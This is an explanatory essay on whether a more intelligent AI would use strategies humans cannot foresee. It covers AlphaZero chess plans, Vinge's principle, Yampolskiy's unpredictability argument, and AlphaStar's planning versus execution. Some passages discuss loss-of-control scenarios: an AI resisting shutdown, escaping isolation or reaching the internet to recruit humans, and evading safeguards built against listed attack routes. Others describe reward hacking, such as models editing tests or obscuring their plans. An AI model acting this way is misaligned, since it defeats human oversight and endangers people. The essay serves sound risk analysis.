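# Whether greater intelligence yields strategies humans cannot anticipate

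## What it means for a strategy to be unforeseen

Writers on the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often argue that a system much more intelligent than people would pursue its goals in ways people could not anticipate. The argument draws on the experience of losing to a stronger player, and on games such as chess and Go, in which computers have outclassed the best humans for years. It matters to whether people could keep control of such a system, since someone who cannot foresee a plan may be unable to block it. How much the argument establishes depends on what "could not anticipate" means.

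*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from chess. White's queen and rooks are putting pressure on a weakened black king, and most players would capture on the square h5 with a rook and continue the attack. AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess without studying human games, instead moves the queen back to c1 and starts to shift White's pieces to the other side of the board. This is the only plan that keeps White's advantage, even though the retreat eases the pressure on the black king and the regrouping is slow enough to give Black time to respond.

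Someone who calls this plan unforeseeable could mean that no human player would have thought of it, that a strong player would have rejected it on seeing it, or that nobody could say afterwards why it worked. Evidence for one of these claims is often weak evidence for another.

### Strategy, execution and exploit

A strategy, or plan, is a rule or sequence of choices that determines what to do in each situation to reach a goal. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over*, describe it as a rule for choosing each action based on all earlier actions. The queen's retreat to c1 is a single move that makes sense only as part of the regrouping that follows.

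Execution is how quickly and precisely a player carries out a plan. If two tennis players both plan to attack the opponent's backhand, the one with more accurate shots will win more points.

An exploit is a strategy that succeeds by taking advantage of a flaw in a system, a test or an opponent. Examples include entering a network through a software bug and steering a chess game toward a type of position that the opponent always misplays. Some exploits take great ingenuity to find and others take almost none, so a successful exploit may reveal more about the flaw than about the planner's ingenuity.

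### Unnamed, unrecognised and unexplained strategies

A strategy is unnamed if nobody had put forward it or its specific kind as a live possibility before its use. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties*, an entry in an online reference work on AI safety, uses the term "cognitively uncontainable" for agents that produce such strategies, meaning that people cannot effectively imagine or search the agent's options in some domain. No agent is uncontainable at noughts and crosses on paper, because a person can work through every possible game. In a real match against a human opponent, an agent could have options beyond the moves on the board, since the opponent might accept a bribe or lose concentration. Arbital calls a domain rich when it is open in this way, so that people cannot search all the options or easily rule outcomes out using the rules they know.

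The words "specific kind" matter because every strategy has already been named if the description is abstract enough. Schut and colleagues had this difficulty when deciding whether AlphaZero's ideas were new to humans, because describing a new idea in ordinary language makes it resemble old ones. In one of their positions, AlphaZero moves a bishop to g5 to provoke a pawn advance to h6, then retreats the bishop. Provoking a weakness this way is an old idea, but its purpose here is unfamiliar. With the black pawn on h6, White can later give up the queen for a bishop and a knight and stand better, whereas the same sacrifice loses if the pawn has not moved. A commentator who had said "White may try to provoke a weakness" would have identified the theme without foreseeing the plan. A reasonable test of whether a strategy was foreseen is whether the earlier description was specific enough for someone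 to prepare against it.

An unrecognised strategy is one that experts fail to judge as good even when they see it. Arbital gives the example of a person from the eleventh century who looks at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner and, without the relevant physics, cannot tell that the device cools a room. Arbital ties this stronger condition to domains where people do not know all the rules, but it can also arise in chess, where everybody knows them. In the preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested four top grandmasters on positions in which AlphaZero had found an unusual plan, let them study AlphaZero's analysis, and then tested them on new positions of the same kinds. In the final test, the grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their written comments but did not recognise it as the best and chose a different one. The researchers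 suspected that the players fell back on strategies they knew better.

The reverse also happens. Many chess puzzles have solutions that almost nobody finds and that everybody accepts within seconds of seeing them.

The remaining kind is the unexplained strategy. Experts accept it because it has won, or because a computer has proved that it wins, but they cannot explain its success in terms they could use elsewhere. The clearest examples come from chess endgame databases. To build one, programmers start from every checkmate position and work backwards, marking the positions from which one side can force mate in one move, then in two, and so on until they find no more winning positions. The chess diary entry *Rook handling* (2005) reports that Marc Bourzutschky and Yakov Konoval used such a database to find a forced win 290 moves long. The previous record was a 243-move win with a rook and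 knight against two knights, which Lewis Stiller had found fifteen years earlier. The calculation guarantees the result, but long stretches of such a win look aimless to a human reader. Barak and Edelman similarly point out that the only explanation for a computer's queen sacrifice may be an enormous tree of moves and countermoves.

### Which people, with what tools and how much time

Each of these descriptions is relative to a particular person at a particular time. A strategy that a club player would never name may be routine for a grandmaster, and the grandmaster may know more after a day of study. At the 1992 Linares tournament, Jan Timman and Jonathan Speelman adjourned a game in a position that could lead to an ending with two bishops against a knight. Chess theorists had long considered that ending generally drawn, until computer databases showed that the bishops usually win. According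 to *A Database as a Second*, Timman used the break to study published computer analysis of the ending, then defeated Speelman. His knowledge of the ending had improved without any change in his intelligence.

People's ability to forecast can differ greatly, even without special tools. *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2016) draws on Philip Tetlock's forecasting tournaments, in which volunteers estimated the probability of political events, such as whether North Korea would launch a new missile by a given date. The best participants, whom Tetlock called superforecasters, were more accurate about events 300 days away than the other forecasters were about events 100 days away. An observer who tested only the other forecasters would have greatly underestimated how far ahead people can forecast.

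Tools may matter most. A player with access to AlphaZero could find the retreat to c1 by running the program. Barak and Edelman argue that the contest worth studying is between an AI system that makes its own long-term plans and humans who also have AI tools. On that view, showing that a strategy would surprise an unaided expert in an afternoon tells us little about whether a well-equipped organisation could have anticipated it in a year. The claim that humans could not anticipate a strategy is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which humans, and what resources and how much time they had.

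### Faster thought, more thinkers and better thought

"More intelligent" also needs a careful definition. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* divides the idea into three forms, which the reading guide *Superintelligence 5* summarises.

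A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. If it ran a thousand times faster, it could put nearly three years of thought into a plan in a day, but a person with three years could in principle reach the same plan. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together, and it is strongest on problems that divide into parts. Its plans may be vast, though an ordinary mind may be able to work out each part. A quality superintelligence need not be faster than a human, but it can carry out intellectual tasks that humans cannot manage in practice. Bostrom compares this to the gap between humans and other animals. Chimpanzees could not plan a lawsuit even if they had more time or worked in greater numbers.

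Only quality superintelligence, then, clearly implies different plans. The other forms may still produce plans that nobody identifies in time, because human opponents seldom have three years to match one day of machine thought. According to the guide, each form could also eventually lead to the others, for instance if a fast mind used its extra time to design a better one. Barak and Edelman object that quality superintelligence is not well defined, and suggest that it would presumably emerge from enough speed and parallel computation. If they are right, thinking for longer and thinking differently are not cleanly separate, and a planner could get from one to the other with more computation alone.

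Schut and colleagues make a similar distinction for existing programs. A machine may outperform people through raw computing power, new ways of reasoning over knowledge people already have, or knowledge people lack. Their study excludes raw computing power.

### Tree search, self-play, ratings and reward hacking

Much of the evidence on new strategies comes from game-playing programs, most of which choose their moves by tree search. The program examines its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers to those replies, and so on, which produces a branching tree of continuations. It cannot follow every branch to the end of the game, because with about 30 legal moves in a typical chess position, looking two moves ahead for each side already gives 30 × 30 × 30 × 30 = 810,000 sequences. So the program stops at some depth, scores the positions there, and works backwards, assuming each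 side picks its best move. It can choose to sacrifice its queen if the positions at the end of those branches score well enough. AlphaZero uses a selective version, Monte Carlo tree search, in which a neural network suggests promising moves and estimates who is winning, so that most of the computation goes to a small part of the tree.

The network acquires its judgement through self-play, in which the program plays against copies of itself. Training adjusts the network to predict more accurately the results of those games and the moves that the search preferred. A better network improves the search, which produces better games to learn from. The program uses no human games, so human habits do not limit what it tries. *The Problem*, a Machine Intelligence Research Institute essay warning that superhuman AI would probably cause human extinction, reports that AlphaGo Zero went from no knowledge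 of Go to far beyond any human player in three days of such training.

Players and programmers measure strength with Elo ratings, numbers inferred from the results of games. If player A has rating R_A and player B has rating R_B, then A's expected score per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as ½, is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Suppose A's rating is 3,200 and B's is 2,800. The exponent is −400/400 = −1, so E_A = 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91, and A should score roughly 91 points from 100 games. The expected score depends only on the difference between the ratings. Because a rating summarises results, it cannot show whether the stronger player had better plans or made fewer mistakes.

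Scores can also mislead because of reward hacking, which means scoring well on the literal terms of a task while failing its purpose. For example, a program meant to fix faulty code might edit the tests so that the code passes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) counts reward hacking among the growing experimental evidence of deceptive capabilities, and cites work in which models learned to obscure their plans to reward hack. A reward hack may well be unnamed, meaning that the test's designers never thought of it, and still require very little planning.

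### Defences against listed routes

The question matters for catastrophic risk because people usually build defences against the routes of attack they have already listed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) discusses loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control with no clear way to regain it. It suggests assessing this risk more concretely by tracking specific abilities that serve as warning signs, such as autonomous replication and resistance to shutdown.

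AI companies' safety frameworks, which set out how a company will assess and limit severe risks, often start from lists too. One set of criteria in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) includes a capability for tracking only if someone can identify a causal path from it to severe harm. This is a sensible way to limit the list, but it leaves out any harm whose path nobody has yet imagined. The same evaluation gave one framework 0% for identifying unknown risks because the framework described no procedure for seeking out new kinds of risk before release. Even the known paths have been worked out in little detail, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* names a lack of detailed threat modelling as a key gap in the evidence on loss of control.

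A list of forbidden strategies cannot stop an unnamed one, because nobody thought to include it. Arbital adds that forbidding strategies one at a time would push a powerful planner towards the nearest strategy that nobody had blocked. Expert review of proposed actions could still catch an unnamed strategy, but not one that is also unrecognised, because the reviewers could not tell what it would achieve. If a strategy is unexplained, defenders may repair the wrong thing after an attack because they do not know why it worked.

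Some defences need less foresight. Many different plans would require the ability to resist shutdown, so people can watch for that ability without guessing the plan. Barak and Edelman point to formally verified software, whose security properties people prove mathematically. Such a proof can rule out a whole class of attacks without anyone listing them, as long as its assumptions hold in the real system.

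Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argue that the smarter an AI is, the harder its exact actions are to predict and the easier it is to predict that it will reach its goal, a combination called Vingean uncertainty. They make this argument in *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, a page that accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The book's reviewer in Lawfare considers it still an open question whether an AI with goals contrary to human interests would actually succeed against humanity. Barak and Edelman argue that the world is too chaotic for elaborate long-range plans to give an AI an insurmountable advantage over people who have AI tools of their own.

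## Why a stronger planner's moves are hard to predict but its success is not

In 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. If you could predict Deep Blue's move in every position, you could play at least as well as it does by making those moves yourself. You cannot play that well, so there must be positions in which you cannot predict its move. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* states the general rule that when a domain is too complicated for perfect play, less intelligent agents cannot predict the exact moves of more intelligent ones. The principle is named after Vernor Vinge, a science fiction writer who ran into the problem when he tried to write about characters more intelligent than any human.

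An observer who cannot predict a stronger player's moves may still be able to predict the result. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, Mr G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell the two apart by their moves, so he would guess the same move for either man, the one that looked best to him. Yet he expects Kasparov to win, and a draw or a loss would count against that belief. He compares this to being driven to the airport by a friend through an unfamiliar city, when a passenger cannot predict each turn but is confident about the destination. This is Vingean uncertainty, which Yudkowsky described in *Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) as "a weird balance between the unpredictability of actions and the predictability of outcomes".

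### Two opponents with the same likely moves

Suppose that in each chess position you see three reasonable moves, and you think the first has a 60% chance of being the best move, the second 30%, and the third 10%. Suppose too that these estimates are accurate, so that over many positions your first choice is best 60% of the time. You play one game against a top engine, which we assume for simplicity always finds the best move. You play another against an opponent who picks one of your three moves at random, with chances of 60%, 30% and 10%.

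You would make the same bets on the next move in both games. The engine plays your first choice 60% of the time because that is how often it is best, and the random opponent does so because those are the odds of the draw. But the draw has no connection with which move is best, so the random opponent finds the best move with probability

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.46

You can do better than that by always playing your first choice.

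| Player | Chance of finding the best move | Best moves expected in 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Top engine | 100% | 40 |
| You, playing your first choice | 60% | 24 |
| Random opponent | 46% | about 18 |

You can therefore expect to lose to the engine and beat the random opponent, although a full forecast would also include how much each mistake hurts the player who makes it.

A surprising move also means something different in each game. If the random opponent plays your third choice, the move still has only a 10% chance of being best, and you will probably gain from it. If the engine plays it, you learn that you misjudged the position. Go players had a similar experience in 2016 with Move 37, an unexpected move by the program AlphaGo.

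Some commenters on *Belief in Intelligence* doubted that there was anything special about being able to predict an outcome but not the steps leading to it. One pointed out that nobody can calculate a pinball's path, yet everybody knows it will end up in the hole at the bottom. Another replied that if you know the chances of each bounce, you can work out where the ball will finish, but knowing the chances of each of Kasparov's chess moves doesn't tell you who will win. For that, you also need to know that he is trying to win.

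A third commenter offered a better comparison, a thermostat set to 20°C. You can predict the room's temperature but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and how many people are in the room. So even a very simple device can combine unpredictable actions with a predictable result, and the combination is not in itself a sign of intelligence. In chess, however, both players can see the whole board, so the uncertainty comes only from the weaker player's inability to work out what follows from the position.

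### What the argument rules out

The argument shows only that some of your predictions must fail. You could still be right about most moves, and evidence from chess suggests that people could predict many of them. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) compared the moves of human players with the choices of Leela, a neural-network chess engine. Strong versions of Leela chose the human's move up to 46% of the time. One strong version matched about 40% of human moves, whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900. Someone who guessed that this version would play the same move as a modest club player would have been right in about two positions out of five. The wrong guesses would include the positions where Leela found a better move than the human did.

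Failing to predict someone's moves does not show that they are stronger than you. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) tested Allie, a program that learned to imitate human players. Allie predicted human moves better than the other programs tested, but still got only 55.9% of them right. It did much better on some kinds of move, predicting 74% of castling moves and about 87% of pawn promotions. Human moves also became more predictable as the game went on.

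Arbital's version of the principle also requires that the prediction be made "without machine aid". A reader objects in the comments that a person could predict every move by carrying out Deep Blue's calculations with pencil and paper. That is true, but if a program examines 100 million positions a second, a person who managed one a second would need more than three years to reproduce one second of its search. The basic argument also still holds, because a person who had finished the calculation could play the resulting move and would be as strong as the program. The same applies to someone who runs a copy of the program.

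Knowing an opponent's strategy would remove much of the opponent's advantage. *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) uses game theory to argue that no AI could outperform a human in every game if three assumptions hold: the human has access to the AI's strategy, the human chooses the best response to it, and the AI cannot control or exactly predict the human's choice. Without that access, the human has to guess the AI's strategy, and if the guess is wrong, the AI may outperform the human.

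### Yampolskiy's proof

In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy extends the argument from games to any system more intelligent than every human. He defines unpredictability as people's inability to predict "precisely and consistently" which actions a system will take to reach its objectives, even if they know its final goals. He gives a proof by contradiction. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions. That person could make the same decisions, and so would be as intelligent as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition more intelligent than any person, so the supposition must be false.

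This is Vinge's principle again, with the definition of superintelligence in place of Deep Blue's playing strength. It has the same limits, and Yampolskiy accepts the main one when he says that statistical predictions can still do better than chance. He also stresses that knowing the system's goal does not help predict its exact actions, and he proposes measuring unpredictability with Bayesian surprise, the size of the change in an observer's beliefs after an observation.

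The measure distinguishes the two chess opponents. If the engine plays your third choice, your confidence that this was the best move goes from 10% to 100%, which is a surprise of log₂(1/0.1), or about 3.3 bits. If the random opponent plays the same move, your beliefs about which move is best do not change, so the surprise is zero. Yampolskiy suggests as a rule of thumb that surprise grows in proportion to the gap in intelligence, but offers no evidence.

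He also links his result to Rice's theorem, which says that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether that program has a given non-trivial behaviour. The connection is weaker than it may seem, because the theorem covers unintelligent programs as well as intelligent ones and does not rule out proving facts about a particular program.

Yampolskiy's conclusion that unpredictability makes a completely safe AI impossible does not follow, because safety does not always require people to predict exact actions. Deep Blue's programmers could not foresee its moves, but they knew that it would try to win and that its only output was a chess move. Arbital extends this to anyone who designs a more capable agent. The designer must approve the design without knowing exactly what the agent will perceive, think or do, and so has to reason about its behaviour more abstractly.

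Such reasoning can succeed. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Israeli and Goldenfeld, who found that simpler rules could predict the large-scale behaviour of some processes whose details nobody can predict without running them step by step.

### Uncontainable agents and rich domains

Vinge's principle concerns single moves, but an observer who predicts none of them might still have thought of the plan behind them. Cognitive uncontainability also covers whole plans. The term refers to the limits of human imagination, not to whether people can physically confine the agent.

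Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a cause of uncontainability other than greater intelligence. An agent that is less capable than a human overall can still surprise people because it searches among options they find hard to consider. Arbital suggests that most anecdotes about surprising algorithms are of this type. In a well-known example, an evolutionary algorithm, which improves designs by random variation and selection, was supposed to produce a clock circuit but arranged the transistors into a radio instead. The algorithm had no understanding of electronics and was not a better planner than a human engineer. Many surprises from AI systems are therefore evidence that the systems search differently from people, not that they plan better.

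In the strong form of uncontainability, people also cannot recognise the agent's best strategy as a solution, just as a person from the eleventh century who was shown an air conditioner would not see how it could cool a house. That person could understand a plan to run cold river water over the surfaces of the house, even without having thought of it. MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017) uses a similar comparison to define "magic". To people in 1517, the magic of 2017 would be strategies that they could not recognise as solutions beforehand, because the strategies depend on laws nobody then knew. On this account, quick or clever thinking is not enough to make an agent strongly uncontainable. The agent must also have learned something relevant that people do not know.

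Whether an agent can be uncontainable also depends on how rich the domain is. A domain is rich if people cannot search all the options and cannot easily use the known rules to rule outcomes out. Noughts and crosses on paper meets neither condition. Chess and Go meet the first, but some outcomes are still impossible under their rules. A bishop that starts on a light square will never reach a dark one, however good the player. A match of noughts and crosses played in the physical world is richer than Go as a formal game. An example on Arbital is a program that turns its own transistors into a radio transmitter, reaches the internet and pays a bystander to punch the opponent. The human brain, the internet and the physical world as a whole are richer still.

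*To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that better strategies need not look strange, even in the real world. In its example, a superintelligent adviser to a paperclip factory would probably recommend good equipment, economies of scale, cheap metals and sites near energy and raw materials, as human consultants already do. Its advice would be better, but people would recognise it as advice about making paperclips. This is plausible for a mature industry, but less so for problems where the relevant science is incomplete, as it was for cooling houses in the eleventh century.

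In *Davidmanheim's Shortform*, Manheim asks whether the idea of achievements wholly beyond human comprehension is coherent. He is unsure what it would mean to call a superintelligent composer's music a work of genius if it sounded like static to every human. He also argues that cities humans could not make sense of would be ineffective cities. The value of both music and cities depends on how humans respond to them. But an air conditioner cools a room whether or not anyone there understands it, so Manheim's doubt applies less to strategies with physical or military results.

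### Whether the claim is testable

According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), it is hard to describe concretely what a misaligned AI would do because uncertainty about a system's actions, known as Vingean uncertainty, increases with the system's capability.

A sceptic may find this explanation too convenient. If the sceptic asks how an AI would get past a particular safeguard, the answer may be that it would do something nobody can imagine. That answer can be given for any safeguard and can justify any fear, and no evidence could refute it in advance.

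In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a related complaint about Yudkowsky and Soares's book, though they mainly criticize its account of AI motives and say little about unimaginable strategies. They argue that a theory is unfalsifiable in practice if it makes predictions only about future superintelligent systems and none about earlier ones. They also give the example of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. The cookies could be part of a plot to poison everyone, but that is implausible without specific evidence. By the same reasoning, an unimagined plan is not likely just because nobody can exclude it.

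People can test predictions made under Vingean uncertainty when they can run repeated contests. Anyone who believes Kasparov is stronger than Mr G. expects him to win, and a few games could discredit that belief. Anyone who doubts that a chess engine is superhuman can play it a hundred times. A forecast of success is harder to justify when people extend it from a domain with a long record to one with none. For example, a perfect record at chess is poor evidence that an agent can persuade officials or run a laboratory.

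Barnett and colleagues expect evidence of that kind to arrive gradually, since AI systems should pass through a stage in which they can resist control in some circumstances but not others. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that safety methods that work on weaker systems must also work, on the first attempt, on a system that could defeat everyone. Their disagreement depends on how gradual the change will be, which Vinge's principle does not settle.

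If nothing about a superintelligence were foreseeable, nobody would have grounds for reassurance, but nobody could say whether a given precaution would help either. Vingean uncertainty is the more modest claim that a stronger planner's moves are hard to predict but the outcome is not. Confidence in that outcome still needs its own support.

### Bounds on what any strategy could use

One can reply to the sceptic by considering what every strategy would need. Any plan takes time, and a plan with physical effects also needs energy, materials and some way of acting on the world. Limits on these apply even to plans that nobody has thought of. The physicist Michael Nielsen, whom Yampolskiy quotes, recommended using the laws of physics to exclude possibilities even in a world that AI dominates. Special relativity, for example, gives strong reasons to think that no agent can send a signal faster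 than light. People can also find new limits in existing theories. In 1982 physicists used only quantum mechanics known since the 1920s to prove that no device can copy an unknown quantum state. Chaos may also restrict planners by limiting how far ahead anyone can forecast.

Some writers think this kind of reasoning underestimates the gap in knowledge. An episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2025) describes the dispute as between speculators, who imagine a superintelligence building nanomachines or escaping from a computer with no network connection, and more sober thinkers, who answer that such feats might be physically impossible. The speculators respond that everything looks impossible to someone not intelligent enough to see how to do it. A chimpanzee at the top of a tree might feel safe from humans because it could never predict arrows, ladders, chainsaws or helicopters.

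The chimpanzee was wrong to rely on a list of the ways it knew to climb a tree, as defenders do when they block only the attacks they know. A well-tested law is different, because an invention can use newly discovered facts and still obey it. Helicopters and air conditioners both obey conservation of energy. Air conditioners used facts unknown in the eleventh century, but they broke no regularity that people then had carefully tested. Yampolskiy quotes a supporting example from Arbital: chemists know the rules of their subject so precisely that even an arbitrarily intelligent agent should be unable to turn lead into gold with non-radioactive reagents.

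Arbital also gives two reasons to expect surprises. One is that human psychology is complicated and poorly understood, and people have often been astonished by newly discovered ways to manipulate others. The other is that past generations wrongly thought they understood the world, and ours may be making the same mistake. The second reason calls for some caution even about physics, but the first matters more in practice, because limits that depend on how people will behave are much less secure than limits that depend on chemistry.

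*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) argues that exceptional intelligence alone does not establish danger, because its effects depend on the system's resources, permitted actions and safeguards. A model that only produces text has fewer direct ways to act than one that controls tools and infrastructure. However, people or other software may act on the text, operators may later give the model a larger role, and some systems may be able to obtain more resources themselves. So the claim that a system cannot reach the internet holds only while its connections stay the same and people know about all of them.

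General principles can also support positive predictions. Finney (1998) observed on an online mailing list that ants can predict some aspects of human behaviour despite the enormous difference in intelligence. Bostrom, in a comment that Yampolskiy reproduces, suggested that if several independent superintelligences competed with one another, economic reasoning would let us predict part of what they did. Such predictions are much less detailed than a list of moves, but they may be enough to show which resources need protection.

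### Unexpected strategies and harmful ones

A strategy can benefit people who didn't expect it. A passenger going to the airport benefits when the driver knows turns that the passenger doesn't, and a doctor's unexpected diagnosis may save the patient.

Yampolskiy is more pessimistic. He says that infinitely many paths lead to any desirable state of the world, and that the great majority of them are unsafe or have bad side effects. Even if he is right, we cannot infer from this how often a planner would choose a harmful path, because planners do not choose at random. Most ways to drive across a city involve hitting something, but competent drivers nearly always avoid them. The claim gives more reason for concern when the planner's goal leaves out something people care about. A driver whose only aim was to reach the airport quickly might jump every red light, so a passenger who was sure of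 arriving on time could still be in danger.

It therefore matters a great deal whether the observer knows the planner's goal. In chess, the rules define the goal. For advanced AI, Yudkowsky and Soares themselves write that a system's eventual preferences would be "practically impossible to predict" (quoted by Barnett and colleagues). If so, an observer could be confident that the system would get what it wanted without knowing what that was.

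The theory of instrumental convergence partly addresses this problem. It holds that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as acquiring energy or computing power, because these are useful for almost any goal. If so, an observer could expect a capable agent to seek resources even without knowing its final goal. Sienicki and Sienicki accept only a conditional version of the theory. More resources can help with some goals in some environments, but acquiring them has drawbacks and may provoke a response, and a system that would benefit from them may not have learned to seek them.

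## How to tell a better plan from better execution

A program that beats every human at a game may have better plans, or it may carry out ordinary plans faster and more accurately than a person. The difference matters when people use the program's record to forecast its success in other activities. Perfect control of soldiers in a video game would help little in a negotiation, but a general ability to find better plans could help a lot.

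### Swapping planners and executors

The cleanest test gives each side's plans to the other side to carry out. Suppose a human and an AI system each write a plan for the same game. A human player and an AI player then each carry out both plans, many times, against the same opponents. The results might look like this (the win rates are invented):

| | Human execution | AI execution | Gain from AI execution |
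|---|---|---|---|
| Human plan | 50% | 80% | +30 points |
| AI plan | 45% | 90% | +45 points |
| Gain from AI plan | −5 points | +10 points | |

With the human player, changing from the human plan to the AI plan lowers the win rate by 5 points. With the AI player, the same change raises it by 10 points. Statisticians call the difference between these two effects the interaction:

(90 − 80) − (45 − 50) = 10 − (−5) = 15 points

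If the AI plan had won 60% of games with the human player, the interaction would be zero, and the AI plan would be 10 points better whoever carried it out. In the table, it is better only for a player who can carry it out. The plan might rely on pulling each damaged soldier back a fraction of a second before the enemy kills it. People who tried this would lose their soldiers and do worse than with their usual plan. A coach would be right to tell human players to ignore the AI plan, even though it is the best one available to the AI.

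The table also shows why there may be no single answer to how much of an AI's advantage comes from planning. The win rate of the AI with its own plan is 40 percentage points higher than that of the human with the human plan. If you change the player first and the plan second, execution accounts for 30 of those points and planning for 10. If you change the plan first, planning lowers the win rate by 5 points and execution raises it by 45. Neither order is more correct. Someone who knew only the 50% and 90% win rates could not calculate either split.

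Anyone who runs this test has to choose which decisions count as part of the plan. A complete strategy for a video game would specify which soldier to pull back and when, and leave the executor only the clicking. Planners usually give much shorter plans, such as a list of units to build and a place to attack, and the executor makes the remaining decisions. The shorter the plan, the more of the planner's skill the test counts as execution. Chess largely avoids this problem if the plan includes every move, since a novice can move a queen to c1 as well as a grandmaster can.

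### AlphaStar's matches in the winter of 2018–19

StarCraft II is a video game in which two players gather resources, construct buildings and raise armies to destroy each other's bases. They play in real time, so each must run an economy while directing dozens of units. Execution matters as well as planning, because a player who controls units well can defeat a larger army.

DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (January 2019) reported that a program of that name had beaten two professionals, Dario Wünsch ("TLO") and Grzegorz Komincz ("MaNa"), 5–0 each in private matches the month before. Both men played the Protoss, a type of army that Wünsch did not use professionally but of which Komincz was among the ten strongest players. The program had learned by imitating human games and then by playing against many other versions of itself. Each game used a different version, so neither man could study his opponent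 between games.

AlphaStar averaged 277 actions a minute, against 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took about 350 milliseconds to react. But many of the humans' actions did nothing useful. TLO's keyboard settings registered long runs of repeated commands, and MaNa was fastest early in the game, while switching back and forth between groups of his own units. AlphaStar was fastest in battle, with almost no wasted or misplaced clicks. Five days after the announcement, DeepMind added a note acknowledging that AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. Viewers saw its rate climb briefly to 900 and even 1,500 actions a minute, whereas fast professionals usually peak at 200 to 350 while fighting.

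The fourth game against MaNa was the most disputed. AlphaStar built a large force of Stalkers, mobile units that can teleport a short distance, and MaNa built Immortals, which normally beat them. AlphaStar attacked from several sides with three groups at once, moved damaged Stalkers out of range before they died, and eventually destroyed all the Immortals. An army of Stalkers would have been a poor choice for a human player against that opponent, but it won for AlphaStar, much like the AI plan in the table.

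AlphaStar also kept building workers, the units that gather resources, well past the point at which human players usually stop. Each extra worker adds less income than the last, and building them delays the player's second base, but the player has workers in reserve if the enemy raids the first base. Building extra workers takes little speed and anyone can do it, so if the habit improved AlphaStar's play, the improvement was in planning.

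AlphaStar also had a better view than its opponents. Humans have to move a camera to see different parts of the map, whereas AlphaStar received information about every visible unit at once. DeepMind trained a new version that had to move a camera, and MaNa beat it in an exhibition game. He kept raiding its base with a flying transport, which AlphaStar chased with units that could not shoot at aircraft. The loss could be due to the camera, a weakness that all the versions shared, or shorter training, since this version had trained for only seven days, half as long as the versions that beat MaNa.

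### What each side inferred

DeepMind concluded that AlphaStar won because it made better decisions, both in its overall strategy and in its control of units, and not because it clicked faster, reacted faster or had a better view. It cited the average action rates and an internal ranking in which the camera version was almost as strong as the original. But that ranking came from games between versions of AlphaStar, which all had similarly precise control. It could show that the camera made little difference in those games, but not how much the precision had helped against people.

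Speed was not enough without good decisions, so critics also went too far when they concluded that inhuman control had decided the games or, as some thought, had made strategy almost irrelevant. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin et al., 2019) points out that earlier programs had made tens of thousands of actions a minute and still had never beaten a professional, or even a strong amateur.

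Some experienced players doubted that planning and execution could be separated at all. They thought professionals could already click faster than was useful, and were limited by the time they needed to decide what to click. Withdrawing the right Stalker at the right moment, for example, requires deciding which one to move and when, as well as moving it. If they were right, part of what critics called execution was very fast planning on a small scale.

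The matches therefore showed that AlphaStar could beat strong professionals under those conditions, but not how much its plans contributed to the wins.

### The October 2019 version and the speed-limit test

One test is to slow the program down to human speed and see whether it still wins. DeepMind did this, with advice from professional players, for the version of AlphaStar that Vinyals and colleagues describe. That version used the in-game camera and could make at most 22 actions in any five seconds. It played anonymously on the game's public server and could use all three types of army.

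The October version of AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the top league, with each of the three types of army, and ranked above 99.8% of rated players. Its ratings were 6,275, 6,048 and 5,835. By comparison, TLO's rating averaged 6,336 over his 200 most recent matches, which Vinyals and colleagues used to check their rating method. So AlphaStar could play at a very high level without the whole-map view or the extreme bursts of actions. But it was no longer beating the best humans, so it had not shown that it could outplan them under these limits. The fall from the 5–0 victories does not measure the effect of the limits, because the October version was also trained differently and had to learn three types of army instead of one.

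Whether the new version of AlphaStar was slower than humans depends on the measure. Playing as Protoss, it averaged 205 actions a minute, compared with 234 for its human opponents. But it averaged 187 effective actions a minute, as calculated by the game, compared with the humans' 165, although the humans' peaks were higher.

TLO, who advised on the limits and co-wrote the paper, judged the new version fair, with precise control that a human could in theory match. MaNa could still spot weaknesses, according to DeepMind's second *AlphaStar* post (2019). TLO also thought the limits had improved the strategy. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, he called the earlier style "a little bit degenerate" because it often relied on one type of unit and a single perfectly executed attack, and he saw more varied play under the limits.

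An experiment in the paper supports him. Vinyals and colleagues trained versions of AlphaStar under different action limits and rated them against a fixed set of other programs. They simplified the setting by using one map and shorter training.

| Actions allowed, relative to AlphaStar's normal limit | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
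| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

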